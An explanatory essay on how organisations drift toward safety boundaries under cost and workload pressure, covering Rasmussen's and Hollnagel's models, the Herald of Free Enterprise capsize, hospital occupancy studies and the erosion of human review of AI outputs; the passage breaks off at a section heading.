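# Drift toward the boundary of safe operation under efficiency pressure

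## What it means to drift toward a safety boundary

An organisation drifts toward the boundary of safe operation when many small changes in how people work gradually weaken its protection against accidents, even though each change seems reasonable to the person making it. Safety science has two well-known accounts of this drift. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday work toward the limit beyond which accidents can happen. Erik Hollnagel argued in *The ETTO Principle* (2009) that people and organisations routinely give up some care to save time. Both accounts predate today's AI systems, but organisations that pay people to check the output of those systems face much the same pressures.

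### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium for Dover with its bow doors open, carrying 459 passengers and a crew of 80. It passed the harbour's outer mole about twenty minutes later. Water ran onto the car deck, and the ferry capsized within minutes. The formal investigation confirmed 188 deaths in its report that September, while the British government's record, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, lists 193.

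The assistant bosun, who was responsible for closing the doors, had fallen asleep in his cabin, and the call to stations did not wake him. In *Learning from the past for pro-activity*, Praetorius, Lundh and Lützhöft (2011) summarise the investigation's report, and their summary includes several other people who could have noticed that the doors were open. The officer loading the main vehicle deck was instructed to ensure that the doors were secure, but in practice officers took this to mean checking that someone was at the controls, ready to close them. The master, like every other master who served aboard the ship, assumed that she was fit for sea if he heard no report. The standing orders did not mention the doors. The ship was already fifteen minutes late, and crews worked under constant pressure to clear the berth. Other ships of the company had gone to sea with their doors open before,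 and the owners knew it.

Rasmussen drew the accident as a causal tree whose branches begin well before that evening, mostly ashore. Some lead to the ship's impaired stability: the designers' stability analysis, the extra weight of equipment from the shipyard, truck companies that routinely overloaded their vehicles, and passenger managers who let too many people aboard. Others lead to the way the Herald docked. The berths at Calais and Zeebrugge had different designs, and her docking procedure changed when operations managers transferred her to Zeebrugge. Operations management also imposed time pressure and issued standing orders. The crew's working patterns and some unsafe rules of thumb grew out of all this and the captain's own planning.

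On Rasmussen's reading, each of these people was trying to be cost-effective in their own job. None of them could tell how safe a shortcut was, because that depended on what people in other departments had done. A loading officer who doesn't watch the doors close runs little risk if the master insists on a report before sailing, and the master can skip the report at little risk if the officer watches the doors. Each shortcut looks harmless to the person who takes it, but together they leave the ship dependent on one man waking up to close the doors.

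Rasmussen's tree calls for some caution because it is partly a chart of accidents that could have happened. According to Praetorius and colleagues, the inquiry attributed the capsizing to the open doors, serious negligence by three crew members and the fault of the owners, not to overloaded lorries or excess passengers. Praetorius and colleagues also applied a method of Hollnagel's to the same material. It breaks work into functions (34 of them here) and looks for ways in which ordinary variation in several functions can combine. The researchers found shortcuts that the crew took under pressure for efficiency, but no new causes. Their only source was the inquiry's report, whose writers had already sorted the facts by their own idea of how accidents happen. Zeebrugge clearly illustrates drift, but the claim that cost pressure produced it, though plausible, is an interpretation.

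An organisation's *operating point* is where its actual way of working lies at a given moment relative to its limits on cost, workload and safety. It depends on what people do, even when written rules require something else. The Herald's operating point therefore included the officer's glance at the controls instead of the check in his instructions. The *safety boundary* is the limit beyond which an accident can occur, which Rasmussen calls the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance". The *safety margin* is the distance between the operating point and that boundary. A *gradient* is a steady pressure that makes movement in one direction easier or more rewarding, such as a timetable that rewards a quick departure. *Drift*, which Rasmussen calls migration, is the gradual movement of the operating point toward the safety boundary through many small adaptations.

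*Defence in depth* means having several protective layers, so that one can fail without causing an accident. At Zeebrugge the layers were the assistant bosun, the loading officer and the master. By March 1987 the officer and the master had largely stopped providing protection, but nothing happened to reveal this as long as the assistant bosun turned up to close the bow doors.

### A gamble, an error and a change in the data

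Drift differs from a gamble in what people know. A gambler sees a danger, weighs it against a gain and takes the chance. In drift, each person decides only about a small piece, so nobody makes that choice about the whole. The distinction is less clear in real cases. The Herald's owners knew about the earlier sailings with open doors, and Rasmussen writes that commercial success in a competitive market involves working at the fringes of accepted practice. Someone who works there on purpose has accepted some risk, but in a case of drift they don't know how much margin remains after everyone else has economized too.

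A human error often triggers the accident at the end of this drift, and investigators then tend to treat the error as the cause. Rasmussen notes that accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. He objects that people practically never follow instructions to the letter, so after any accident it is easy to find somebody who broke a rule by doing what everyone did. On this view, if the assistant bosun had woken up, some other ordinary lapse would very likely have triggered an accident on another day. No accident report can confirm what would have happened, but the earlier sailings with open doors support the claim.

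In machine learning, data drift means that the inputs to a statistical model come to differ from the data it was trained on. A model that screens loan applications may get worse when the economy turns, even if nobody has changed the model or how they use it. Drift toward a safety boundary is a change in what people do around the model. The two kinds of drift can combine. If staff check one loan decision in twenty because the model was reliable last year, and its inputs then change, the safety boundary moves toward the operating point, which has not moved.

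### Where the ideas came from

The observation that disasters develop over years predates Rasmussen's model. The British sociologist Barry Turner drew it from public inquiries into three disasters and developed it in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, describes the sequence he proposed. It starts from a notionally normal state, in which people share beliefs about hazards and take matching precautions. During the *incubation period* that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people miss or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes a gap in defences that everyone had thought secure. The disaster follows, then rescue, and eventually people revise their beliefs. Turner's reasons why people miss the build-up include rigid beliefs, a "decoy" problem that draws attention away from a bigger one, the dismissal of complaints from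 outsiders, and a reluctance to fear the worst. He also thought that one person's error could rarely cause a disaster in an area that had seemed secure, because that takes time and the resources of a large organisation.

Turner's scheme is good at explaining why people fail to see the build-up, but less good at explaining what drives it. Rasmussen came to that question from engineering. His group at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous process plants. Comparing their results with accident records led them to study how operators and machines interact, then the people who prepare the operators' work, then management, and finally law and regulation. Rasmussen and Batstone (1989), in *Why Do Complex Organizational Systems Fail?*, reported on a World Bank workshop about organisational failure, and by 1997 Rasmussen had the model of gradients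 and boundaries. Rasmussen and Svedung (2000), in *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, later described the result as a landscape in which people whose daily jobs may have no functional connection each shape part of the path that an accident will sooner or later follow.

*Drifting into failure* (2014), by Sidney Dekker and Shawn Pruchnicki, combines the two lines of thought. It treats drift as the dynamics of Turner's incubation period, when risk rises gradually and people essentially fail to recognise it. Hollnagel's principle focuses more on the individual task, where resources spent on preparing and checking cannot also be spent on doing the work.

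### Human review of AI outputs

Human review is a person's check of an AI system's output or proposed action, before or after it takes effect. Examples include a lawyer reading a contract that a model drafted and a radiologist overriding a diagnostic system. Review can itself be a defence in depth. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the radiologist also reports odd patterns to others. A clinical safety officer looks at the trend, and a governance committee can limit the system to certain groups of patients.

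Human review of outputs takes roughly four forms, from most to least thorough. A person may read every output, a sample of them, or only the cases that software or a user has flagged as doubtful. In the fourth form, nobody reads individual outputs, and a person looks afterwards at summaries, such as monthly error counts.

Writers on AI oversight more often describe where the person stands in relation to a loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving each decision is the strongest control but also the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Aggregate review can handle that volume but detects harm to individuals late. The book recommends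 combining the three approaches according to the stakes.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), following a taxonomy by Baum and Laux, treats the step from in the loop to on the loop as a difference in kind. A person in the loop is a necessary part of producing the output, while a person on the loop stands outside the process and can only correct it. The default therefore changes when the reviewer is away or asleep. An organisation that requires approval of every output sends nothing out, while one that reviews flagged cases sends everything. The master of the Herald was on the loop in this sense. He could have acted on a report of open doors, but he received none and sailed.

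*Review coverage* is the share of outputs that a person checks, and *review depth* is how carefully they check each one. The four forms differ mainly in coverage, but depth can fall while the form stays the same. This happened on the Herald when loading officers began checking that a man was at the controls instead of checking that the door was closed.

Protection depends on both how many outputs are reviewed and how carefully. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 contain a serious fault. A hasty reviewer reads all 1,000 and catches 30 per cent of the faults, which is 6. A careful reviewer reads a random 300 and catches every fault in them, which on average is also 6. The two reviews give the same protection on average, but the hasty reviewer's employer can report complete coverage while the careful reviewer's employer can report only 30 per cent.

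The calculation holds for a random sample. When people read only flagged cases, a good flagging rule can show them most of the faults even if they read few cases, but even the best reviewer cannot catch faults that the rule misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight in general depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are. Its experiment covered one task and one model and did not test how well reviewers performed.

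*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is only a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and the reasoning. It also collects repeated warnings that sign-off replaces substantive review when reviewers have too much to do or when the output reads fluently. The distinction matters legally in the UK, where data protection law treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". According to the data protection regulator's guidance, the ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, a token gesture or rubber stamp does not qualify.

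The depth of review is harder to measure than its coverage, but some signs of it can be observed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the time reviewers take with the time they have, and planting known faults to see how many they catch. It also proposes checking whether reviewers ever overrule the system, because if a reviewer never overrules a system with a measured error rate above zero, no real review is going on.

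In organisations that use AI, the cost and effort of human oversight create pressure toward the boundary. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a survey of research on running machine-learning systems, finds that continuous manual checking raises cost and mental workload, and concludes that organisations need to be selective about where people step in. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, makes the stronger claim that general-purpose AI can deliver the automation it promises only to the extent that human oversight relaxes. That is too strong as a general rule, because checking work is often quicker than producing it, but every hour of review still reduces the saving for which the organisation bought the system.

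Not every cut in review made under pressure from cost and workload is drift. A company may go from reading every output to reading one in ten because it has measured the system's errors and found that they have fallen. In that case the safety boundary has moved further away, the margin may be as wide as before, and someone has decided to make the cut. Another company may reach one in ten after a busy quarter, the departure of a reviewer and months without complaints. Counting the outputs read would not distinguish the two companies. Rasmussen's and Hollnagel's accounts apply to human review of AI to the extent that cost and workload reduce it in small steps, without anyone deciding on the overall reduction or knowing how much margin is left. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 make it possible to begin assessing how well this describes what organisations now do.

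## Rasmussen's model of boundaries and pressures

Rasmussen set out his model in one diagram and a few paragraphs of commentary. The diagram shows a space enclosed by three boundaries. Beyond the boundary to economic failure, an organisation costs more to run than it brings in. Beyond the boundary to unacceptable workload, its staff cannot or will not keep up. The third is the safety boundary. While the operating point stays inside the space, the organisation can cover its costs, its staff can manage the workload, and work continues without accidents.

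People can move within the space because goals and rules never fully determine how a job is done. People choose what to do first, which tools to use and how often to double-check. Rasmussen calls these choices degrees of freedom. In his view, people settle them by trying things out, guided by workload, cost, the risk of failure and the joy of exploration. Each position in the space represents one set of these choices.

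In an imaginary hospital pharmacy, the rules require two pharmacists to check every chemotherapy dose. The rules don't specify whether the second pharmacist should redo the calculation from scratch or read through the first one's working, whether to check each dose as it comes or save them all for the end of the shift, or what to do when the phone rings halfway through a check. Many combinations of these choices are tolerable, and the staff move among them from day to day.

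### Why the movement has a direction

Some of this movement is random, as people adjust to a colleague's illness, a late delivery or a new arrival's different habits. Rasmussen compares these small local changes to Brownian movement, the jostling of molecules in a gas. On their own, they would not move the operating point in any consistent direction, but people learn from them what else is possible. If the second pharmacist just reads through the first one's working one day, both discover that the check can take two minutes instead of ten.

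Two steady pressures then affect which discoveries people keep. Managers supply a cost gradient, for instance through budgets and targets. Workers find an effort gradient, because some ways of doing the job are less tiring than others. The two pressures partly conflict. Longer shifts would save the hospital money but wear out the pharmacists, while hiring a third pharmacist would ease their workload at extra cost. Reading through the working instead of redoing it saves both money and effort, and reduces only the safety margin, which no budget includes.

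Some changes save money and effort without reducing safety, such as better software for calculating doses. But people have good reason to adopt these quickly, so the savings that remain after a while will tend to be those that reduce protection. Rasmussen concludes that the operating point will "very likely" migrate toward the safety boundary, and that an accident may follow if the crossing is irreversible. A wrong dose is still reversible, for example, if a pharmacist notices it before the nurse connects the drip.

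This explanation takes its form from thermodynamics. A physicist can use the walls of a container and the differences in pressure to work out which way a gas will spread, without tracking individual molecules. Rasmussen wanted to describe work at the same level, by its boundaries and gradients rather than by each act and mistake. The model therefore does not predict who will make a mistake or when.

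### The boundary that people perceive

The pharmacists cannot see the real safety boundary, but they have an idea of where acceptable work ends. Rasmussen draws this perceived boundary as a second line inside the real one and labels the gap between them the error margin. The safety margin is the distance from the operating point to the real boundary, so it equals the error margin only when people work at the perceived boundary.

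The error margin absorbs ordinary slips. Suppose the pharmacists consider a read-through the minimum acceptable check, and on a bad day one of them checks only the patient's name. The patient will probably still get the right dose, because the first calculation is usually correct. However, the perceived boundary in the model need not lie on the safe side. The master of the Herald believed he was well within acceptable practice when he sailed.

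Safety campaigns help to determine where people perceive the boundary. In the diagram they supply a counter-gradient that pushes back against the pressures to reduce cost and effort. Rasmussen thinks that this can maintain the margin but that the struggle for a good safety culture "will never end", because campaigns leave those pressures unchanged. Suppose a near miss leads the pharmacy's manager to insist on full recalculation and to audit it for three months. When the audits stop, the budget is still tight and a read-through still takes two minutes, so the pressure to skip the recalculation remains.

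Rasmussen also doubts that better equipment can widen the margin permanently, because people adapt to the new margin and use it. He cites traffic research that found such compensation after the introduction of anti-lock brakes and of separate bicycle paths. The psychologist Gerald Wilde explained such findings by *risk homeostasis*, the idea that people adjust their behaviour to keep perceived risk steady. Rasmussen's explanation is that drivers respond to how the car handles as it nears loss of control, which they feel later with better brakes. This doesn't require them to have an abstract sense of risk. If he is right, drivers should compensate less for a device that leaves the handling unchanged, such as an airbag, than for better brakes. He prefers to make the boundaries of safe operation visible to the people who work near them.

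### Competition, scarcity and slow rules

The strength of the cost gradient depends on what happens outside the organisation. When a rival finds a cheaper way of working and lowers its prices, a company's existing methods may no longer be profitable. In the diagram, the economic boundary has moved inward, and a company that stays where it was will end up outside it. The rival faces the same problem, so both companies must keep adapting. Rasmussen (1989) had already argued in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* that a competitive environment requires endless adaptation and optimisation by management.

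Competition also shortens the period over which managers judge a decision. Rasmussen writes that it focuses them on short-term financial and survival criteria at the expense of welfare, safety and the environment. The pharmacy's saving appears in this quarter's accounts, while the overdose that a full second check would prevent might be years away. A manager whose department may close in the spring has little reason to consider that benefit.

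His analysis of supertanker and ferry accidents suggests that competition can weaken the counter-gradient too. The shipping market was depressed in the 1980s. Insurers and national administrations could in principle have held shipowners to higher standards, but on his account they were under commercial pressure themselves, and competition neutralised them. Owners also influenced the classification societies, which inspect and certify ships, and neither group kept legislators adequately informed.

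Rasmussen overstates the role of commercial competition. He reads the court reports on four accidents as demonstrating migration under the pressure of "an aggressive, competitive environment": the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. But Chernobyl was a Soviet state power station with no commercial competitors. In *Why we need new accident models*, Dekker makes the broader claim that no system, including regulators, is immune to scarcity and competition. A public hospital, for example, has no rival to undercut it, but its fixed budget and waiting list are enough to produce a cost gradient.

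Rules may not prevent drift toward the boundary, because they change more slowly than the work. Rasmussen observed that technology in transport, shipping and manufacturing was changing much faster than management structures, and that legislation lagged further still. A regulator typically needed six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules for a hazard. By then the equipment may be different, and a company can obey every rule while working close to a boundary that the rules do not describe.

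American regulators responded to this delay partly by relying on a general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards but lets them decide how. This duty does not go out of date when the machinery changes, but the people who interpret it are themselves under cost pressure. Rasmussen notes that safety then becomes one more criterion for managers to weigh against the others. He also reports public concern that such rules are too loose to enforce, which led governments to demand documents showing how each company complies.

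### Against "human error" and root causes

If boundaries and gradients produce drift, the actions of the last person to touch the controls don't explain much about an accident. Rasmussen had several reasons for this view besides the observation that people practically never follow instructions to the letter. One is that whoever writes a procedure usually thinks about one task in isolation, while the worker has several under way at once and meets conditions that the writer did not foresee. Civil servants can even strike by following every rule exactly. In nuclear power stations, where procedures are unusually strict, studies still repeatedly found operators modifying them, and the violations looked quite rational given the workload and timing.

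A broken rule therefore does little to distinguish the day of an accident from any other day. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on risk engineering, quotes Dekker's remark that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. An investigator who finds such a departure has learned something about how people work there, but needs further evidence to show that it contributed to the accident.

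The cause an investigation identifies also depends on where the investigator stops. Rasmussen gives the example of a truck that left the road and spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. The driver was going too fast on a narrow stretch in bad conditions. Rasmussen's chart of the accident goes further back, to the transport schedule, the company's priorities under competition, the road maintenance budget, the rules on carrying dangerous goods and the design of the tank. His point is that the aim of the analysis, not the events themselves, determines where it stops. An investigator who wants to punish someone will stop at the driver's speed, but one who wants fewer spills has reason to go on to the schedule or the tank.

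Rasmussen goes further and questions the category of error. People learn a skill by trying variations, some of which go badly. *Reflecting on Jens Rasmussen's legacy*, an assessment of his work, quotes his definition of an error as an "unsuccessful experiment with unacceptable consequences". On most days the same experiment succeeds, and the others in the pharmacy adopt it as a useful trick.

Rasmussen's objection to root causes follows from the same model. He argues that if one trigger had been prevented, another would very likely have taken its place. Once the operating point is close to the safety boundary, normal variation in someone's behaviour is enough to move it across. Removing triggers one by one would then do little good while the pressures stay the same.

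This is persuasive for organisations with many possible triggers and weakened defences, but less so where a single fault can cause most of the harm. If the pharmacy buys infusion pumps that block any dose above a safe maximum, it prevents gross overdoses regardless of why the dose was miscalculated. In the model, these pumps move the safety boundary outward. An investigator looking into a single wrong dose could also have recommended them, so studying particular causes may lead to the right remedy even if it doesn't explain well how the organisation came to need one.

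### Hospitals that "go solid"

The 1997 diagram does not show how an organisation handles a boundary it cannot see. Richard Cook and Rasmussen addressed this in *Going solid* (2005), an article on patient safety. Because only accidents show unambiguously where the safety boundary lies, organisations settle on a limit short of it, the *marginal boundary*, and treat the risk of an accident as acceptably low while the operating point stays inside that limit.

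The marginal boundary resembles the perceived boundary in Rasmussen's 1997 model, but it is also a social norm. Crossing it deliberately breaks the organisation's own standards, and people who notice they have strayed across it return quickly and often describe the episode as a near miss. Because maintaining a margin takes money and effort, many organisations operate close to this boundary most of the time.

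The marginal boundary can itself move. Cook and Rasmussen describe organisations "flirting with the margin", or deliberately working a little beyond this boundary. Usually nothing happens, and after enough repetitions people come to regard the new position as normal, a process Cook and Rasmussen call marginal creep. Suppose the pharmacy's norm is fifteen chemotherapy doses per pharmacist per shift. The staff manage eighteen on a busy Friday, then on several Fridays, and by the summer the rota assumes eighteen. A painful and well-publicised accident usually moves the boundary back inward in one step, after which the creep can begin again.

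An organisation's safety depends on the size of its movements as well as its distance from the boundary. An organisation that works near the margin may avoid accidents for a long time if it moves only in small steps, while one that starts far away can reach the boundary in a single jump. The article cites commercial aviation and nuclear power in the United States as industries that keep these movements small. Such organisations hold the marginal boundary fairly fixed, and their members share an accurate idea of where the operating point is.

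In hospitals, large jumps can come from running out of beds. When only intensive care is full, a new patient can wait in the recovery room, and the other departments are barely affected. Once every unit is full, the units become *tightly coupled*, meaning that a small event in one immediately affects the others. Spare beds play the same role in a hospital as steam does in a boiler. A steam boiler is manageable as long as it contains both steam and water, but if it fills completely with water it has "gone solid", in nuclear power slang, and its behaviour changes suddenly and dangerously.

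At a large American hospital, a surgical team was finishing a routine operation when recovery room staff refused to take the patient because the room was full. This was partly because one patient there should have gone straight to intensive care. Someone well enough for an ordinary ward was in the intensive care bed, and a man who was ready to go home was in the ward bed, waiting for a relative to collect him. The operating theatre therefore depended on the relative's arrival. The hospital remained in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each expected operation with an expected discharge, and senior managers took part in decisions about single beds.

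Another team had already anaesthetised a patient when it learned that no intensive care bed would be free after surgery, because the patient due to leave that bed had got worse. The team called off the operation. It had become routine to start surgery expecting a bed to open up instead of waiting until one was free, which looks like marginal creep in a single habit.

Staff in a full hospital also learn to protect their own units. They may report that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for the next one. This helps their unit but prolongs the shortage for everyone. The hospital's finances may improve, since it spreads its fixed costs over more patients. The cost gradient can thus push a hospital into a condition where its operating point can make large jumps, and keep it there.

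### Evidence from German wards

Neither hospital case tests the idea, and the article contains no statistics. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2013) provide relevant statistics in *Stress on the Ward*. They analysed the records of 82,280 patients with six dangerous conditions, including heart attack, stroke and pneumonia, in 256 departments of 83 German hospitals. They expected mortality to stay level while a department still had reserves and to rise steeply once those ran out. The reserves were spare beds, overtime and temporary staff, the option of cancelling elective operations, and the willingness of doctors and nurses to work harder.

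The researchers estimated that the tipping point was 92.5 per cent occupancy. About 17 per cent of the patients experienced a higher level during their first seven days, and high occupancy accounted for one in seven deaths among them. That came to 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the whole sample. The statistical model allowed for an alternative explanation, that busy doctors may send their healthier patients home early, so that those who remain are sicker to begin with.

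The result supports the claim that a hospital can become much more dangerous within a small range of occupancy. It does not show that tight coupling between departments is the reason, because the study measured how full each department was and how many patients died, not how delays spread between them. The 92.5 per cent figure also does not apply to every hospital. Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* reports on a University of Basel study in which smaller hospitals reached their capacity limit much earlier.

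The German figures also fit poorly with the original diagram, where too much work and too little safety are separate boundaries and only crossing the second leads to accidents. *Transgressing the boundaries*, an essay comparing Rasmussen with the safety researcher David Woods, notes that Woods instead describes an envelope of conditions that a system can handle, and that leaving it on any side can end in an accident. Kuntz and colleagues give two reasons why full wards are dangerous. Overloaded staff consciously cut corners, which is the movement toward the safety boundary that Rasmussen describes. They also make more mistakes under stress without choosing to save effort, so the overload does the harm directly, which fits Woods's account.

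### Testing a diagram without units

Cook and Rasmussen call the model descriptive, meaning that it is intended to show how organisations move, not how they ought to. But it is hard to say what evidence would show the model to be wrong. Its axes have no units, and nobody has said how many minutes of checking make up a given distance, or how to combine the effects of a skipped check and a tired nurse. One can always explain an accident by saying that the operating point had reached the boundary, and a decade without accidents by saying that it had not reached it yet. If the accident is the only evidence of where the boundary was, then the statement that crossing it led to the accident is close to circular.

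There may be no definite line between safe and unsafe operation. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, accidents in complex systems come from unexpected combinations of events, so the boundary is fuzzy, and it shifts when technology or the organisation changes. The page also quotes Hollnagel, who objects to the direction of movement in the model. He holds that variation in how people work normally leads to a "drift to success", because people gradually learn to handle uncertainty. Such learning could be part of the diagram's Brownian movements, but the diagram has no gradient toward greater skill.

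Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, tries to supply the missing units for one narrow case, retries between software services. When one service calls another and gets no answer, it often tries again. Retries rescue some calls but add to the load, so engineers limit them. Krasnovsky measured retries as a share of all attempts and compared that share with the limit. In each of two test runs, part of the software made 100 first attempts and 20 retries, a share of 16.7 per cent against a limit of 50 per cent. A simple status report would have been the same for both runs, but the share had just fallen to that level in one and just risen to it in the other.

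Krasnovsky then reassessed the second run with the limit lowered to 20 per cent. The margin shrank from about 33 percentage points to about 3, although the software had behaved the same way. Measurements like these can show whether the operating point or the limit has moved, which the diagram alone cannot do. But engineers had declared the limits, and Krasnovsky has not shown that exceeding them makes a service fail. In the hospital article's terms, the method measures the distance to a marginal boundary. It leaves out the pressures from managers and workload that are supposed to cause the movement.

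Rasmussen answered the demand for general units by writing that the control of a hazard cannot be studied at a general level across systems, and that each type of system needs its own analysis. The diagram then serves as a guide to what to look for. An analyst identifies the people whose decisions affect the hazard and asks what each is trying to achieve, what they can see of the actual situation, and whether they know where the safe limits are. *Exploring patient safety risk in an emergency ward for substance use* uses the model in this way, as the inspiration for a study of how front-line staff respond to workload pressure.

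The hazard also affects how well people can know the boundary beforehand. Small workplace accidents are frequent enough that a company can track its level of safety through injury figures. For ferries, aircraft and hotel fires, people learn mostly by studying the latest disaster. Designers of nuclear plants cannot wait for a disaster, so they calculate in advance which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. The assumptions behind the calculation become limits that operators must respect.

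The objection that the boundary is undefined is much weaker for such a plant, because engineers have written down an approximation of the boundary before anything goes wrong. Rasmussen claimed that most recent major accidents in large industrial systems happened outside these predicted conditions, during periods of excessive competitive pressure, and other researchers could check this claim against the records. He conceded that finding the boundaries for less structured work was "still a research issue". Most offices and hospital wards do this less structured work, and in 2005 Cook and Rasmussen still found few research results on where real organisations' operating points lie.

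The reply is fair, but it makes accidents weaker evidence for the model. An investigator who uses the model will look for cost pressure and shortcuts behind a disaster, and is likely to find them, since most organisations have both. A better test would follow organisations forward in time. It would count against the model if practice stayed as careful as before for years under strong pressure from cost and workload, without sustained pressure in the other direction. Rasmussen and Svedung asked for risk management to be based on measuring or observing the actual level of safety. In the pharmacy, this would mean timing the second check and occasionally planting a wrong dose to see whether it is caught, starting before the budget cut.

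## Hollnagel's trade-off between efficiency and thoroughness

In the pharmacy, the second check takes time that could go to the next patient's dose. Erik Hollnagel, a psychologist who has worked on safety in nuclear power, aviation and health care, based his account on this conflict. He describes the choice people make in each task, rather than the movement of a whole organisation that Rasmussen describes. He had put the idea online by January 2006, when Vinson (2006) discussed it in *Failures and ETTO*, a post on a management blog.

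Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, a set of slides with the same title as his 2009 book, defines the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) as the division of time and effort that people and organisations practically always have to make between preparing an activity and doing it. Preparing includes recognising the situation, choosing what to do and planning it. Hounsgaard (2018), in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle*, defines the two qualities more exactly. People are thorough if they go ahead only when confident that the activity will achieve its aim without unwanted results. They are efficient if they use only as much time, money, materials, staff and effort as they need to get an acceptable result.

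It follows that nobody can maximise efficiency and thoroughness at the same time, and that no activity can succeed without a minimum of each. Someone who keeps preparing may run out of time to act and miss new events, while someone who barely prepares may overlook a missing precondition or see only the result they expected. Both can still be improved. A barcode scanner can make a pharmacist's check quicker and more reliable, but once the pharmacy has the scanner, an extra minute on one prescription again leaves a minute less for the others.

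In principle, people favour thoroughness when safety is the main concern and efficiency when output is. In practice, they usually sacrifice thoroughness, according to the publisher's summary of Hollnagel's *The ETTO Principle*.

### The rules people use

Hollnagel collected the informal rules people use to justify saving time. Hounsgaard lists 17 that concern the work itself, and Hollnagel's slides add habits of individual thinking and of organisations. The table gives examples of all three kinds, with what each one saves and the assumption that must hold for it to be safe.

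| Type | Rule or habit | What it saves | Safe if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-related | "It looks fine" | A closer inspection | Serious faults are visible at a glance |
| Work-related | "It is normally OK, there is no need to check" | The whole check | This case resembles the earlier ones |
| Work-related | "It has been checked earlier by someone else" | Repeating a colleague's work | The colleague looked for the same faults |
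| Work-related | "It will be checked later by someone else" | Getting everything right now | The later check happens and is independent |
| Work-related | "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" | Working out what it is | Few other things look like a Y |
| Individual | Betting on the most frequent explanation | A diagnosis from scratch | Rare explanations are not much more dangerous |
| Individual | Rejecting conflicting information | Reopening a decision | The first judgement was right |
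| Organisational | Negative reporting, in which staff report only problems | Routine confirmations | Silence means that somebody looked |
| Organisational | Reducing redundancy | The cost of a second check | The first check rarely misses anything serious |

These assumptions are usually true, which is why sensible people use the rules. The master of the Herald relied on negative reporting, which had worked whenever the assistant bosun closed the doors. The organisational list also includes the double bind, in which managers tell staff to put safety first but reward them for output. Staff then have to make the trade-off themselves and are likely to take the blame if it goes wrong.

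### Minutes per prescription

Suppose a pharmacist has 420 working minutes in a shift, after breaks and phone calls. Preparing and handing over each prescription takes five minutes, and a full check takes another four. If *n* prescriptions arrive, the pharmacist has 420/*n* − 5 minutes left to check each one.

| Prescriptions per shift | Minutes for each | Minutes left to check each |
|---|---|---|
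| 40 | 10.5 | 5.5 |
| 46 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| 60 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 70 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 84 | 5.0 | 0 |

The pharmacist can fully check up to 46 prescriptions in a shift. If the volume rises from 46 to 60, an increase of less than a third, the time available for each check halves, because the other work on each prescription still takes five minutes. With 60 prescriptions, the pharmacist can either halve the time for every check, which reduces review depth, or check 30 fully and skip the rest, which reduces coverage. Checking all 60 fully would take two hours more than the shift allows.

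The volumes are realistic. Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, report that Japanese law allows a pharmacist at most 40 prescriptions a day, and that pharmacists at two large Taiwanese hospitals averaged 52. The volume may rise because a colleague leaves or because of a tool meant to save time. One doctor in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* expects AI to have this effect.

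### Why shortcuts are hard to see and to forbid

Hollnagel holds that failures come from the same adjustments that produce successes, not from a separate class of errors. His slides give an example from air traffic control at Frankfurt. One instruction to an arriving aircraft takes about 4.7 seconds in the standard wording. Controllers shorten it to about 3.0 seconds, partly by leaving out the name of their station and the confirmation that radar has identified the aircraft. With 50 arrivals an hour and about 14 transmissions for each, controllers make about 700 transmissions an hour. If every transmission were as long as this one, the standard wording would take up 55 minutes of each hour and the short version 35, not counting pilots' replies. The shorter wording helps keep traffic moving, but it may sometimes leave out information a pilot needs.

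Another of Hollnagel's cases comes from a 1931 book on industrial accidents. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick provided. Three of the seven steps in the official method involved the stick. He was working as usual that day, having skipped those steps about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, without injury.

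The trade-off is hard to see because people rarely investigate work that goes well, and a skipped check that would have found nothing leaves no trace. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory puts the accuracy of dispensing in community pharmacies at 98.3 per cent. Someone who skipped one further check would therefore miss nothing about 98 times in 100, but a pharmacy that fills 250 prescriptions a day would still make about four errors in that time.

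The trade-off is also hard to forbid, because a ban would remove both the shortcuts that cause harm and those that keep the work going. Emergency surgery on a broken hip involves about 75 guidelines and policies, and a team that studied them all first would be too late to operate. A manager who orders full checks on 60 prescriptions must also provide the two extra hours needed.

Hollnagel concludes that making such a trade-off is "never wrong in itself". In his view, people must be efficient and thorough at once, and others blame them for being efficient only after learning the outcome. Some trade-off is unavoidable, as he says, but a particular one can be wrong given what the person knew beforehand. The saw operator knew what the blade could do, and using the stick would have taken him only seconds per board.

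### When everyone counts on someone else

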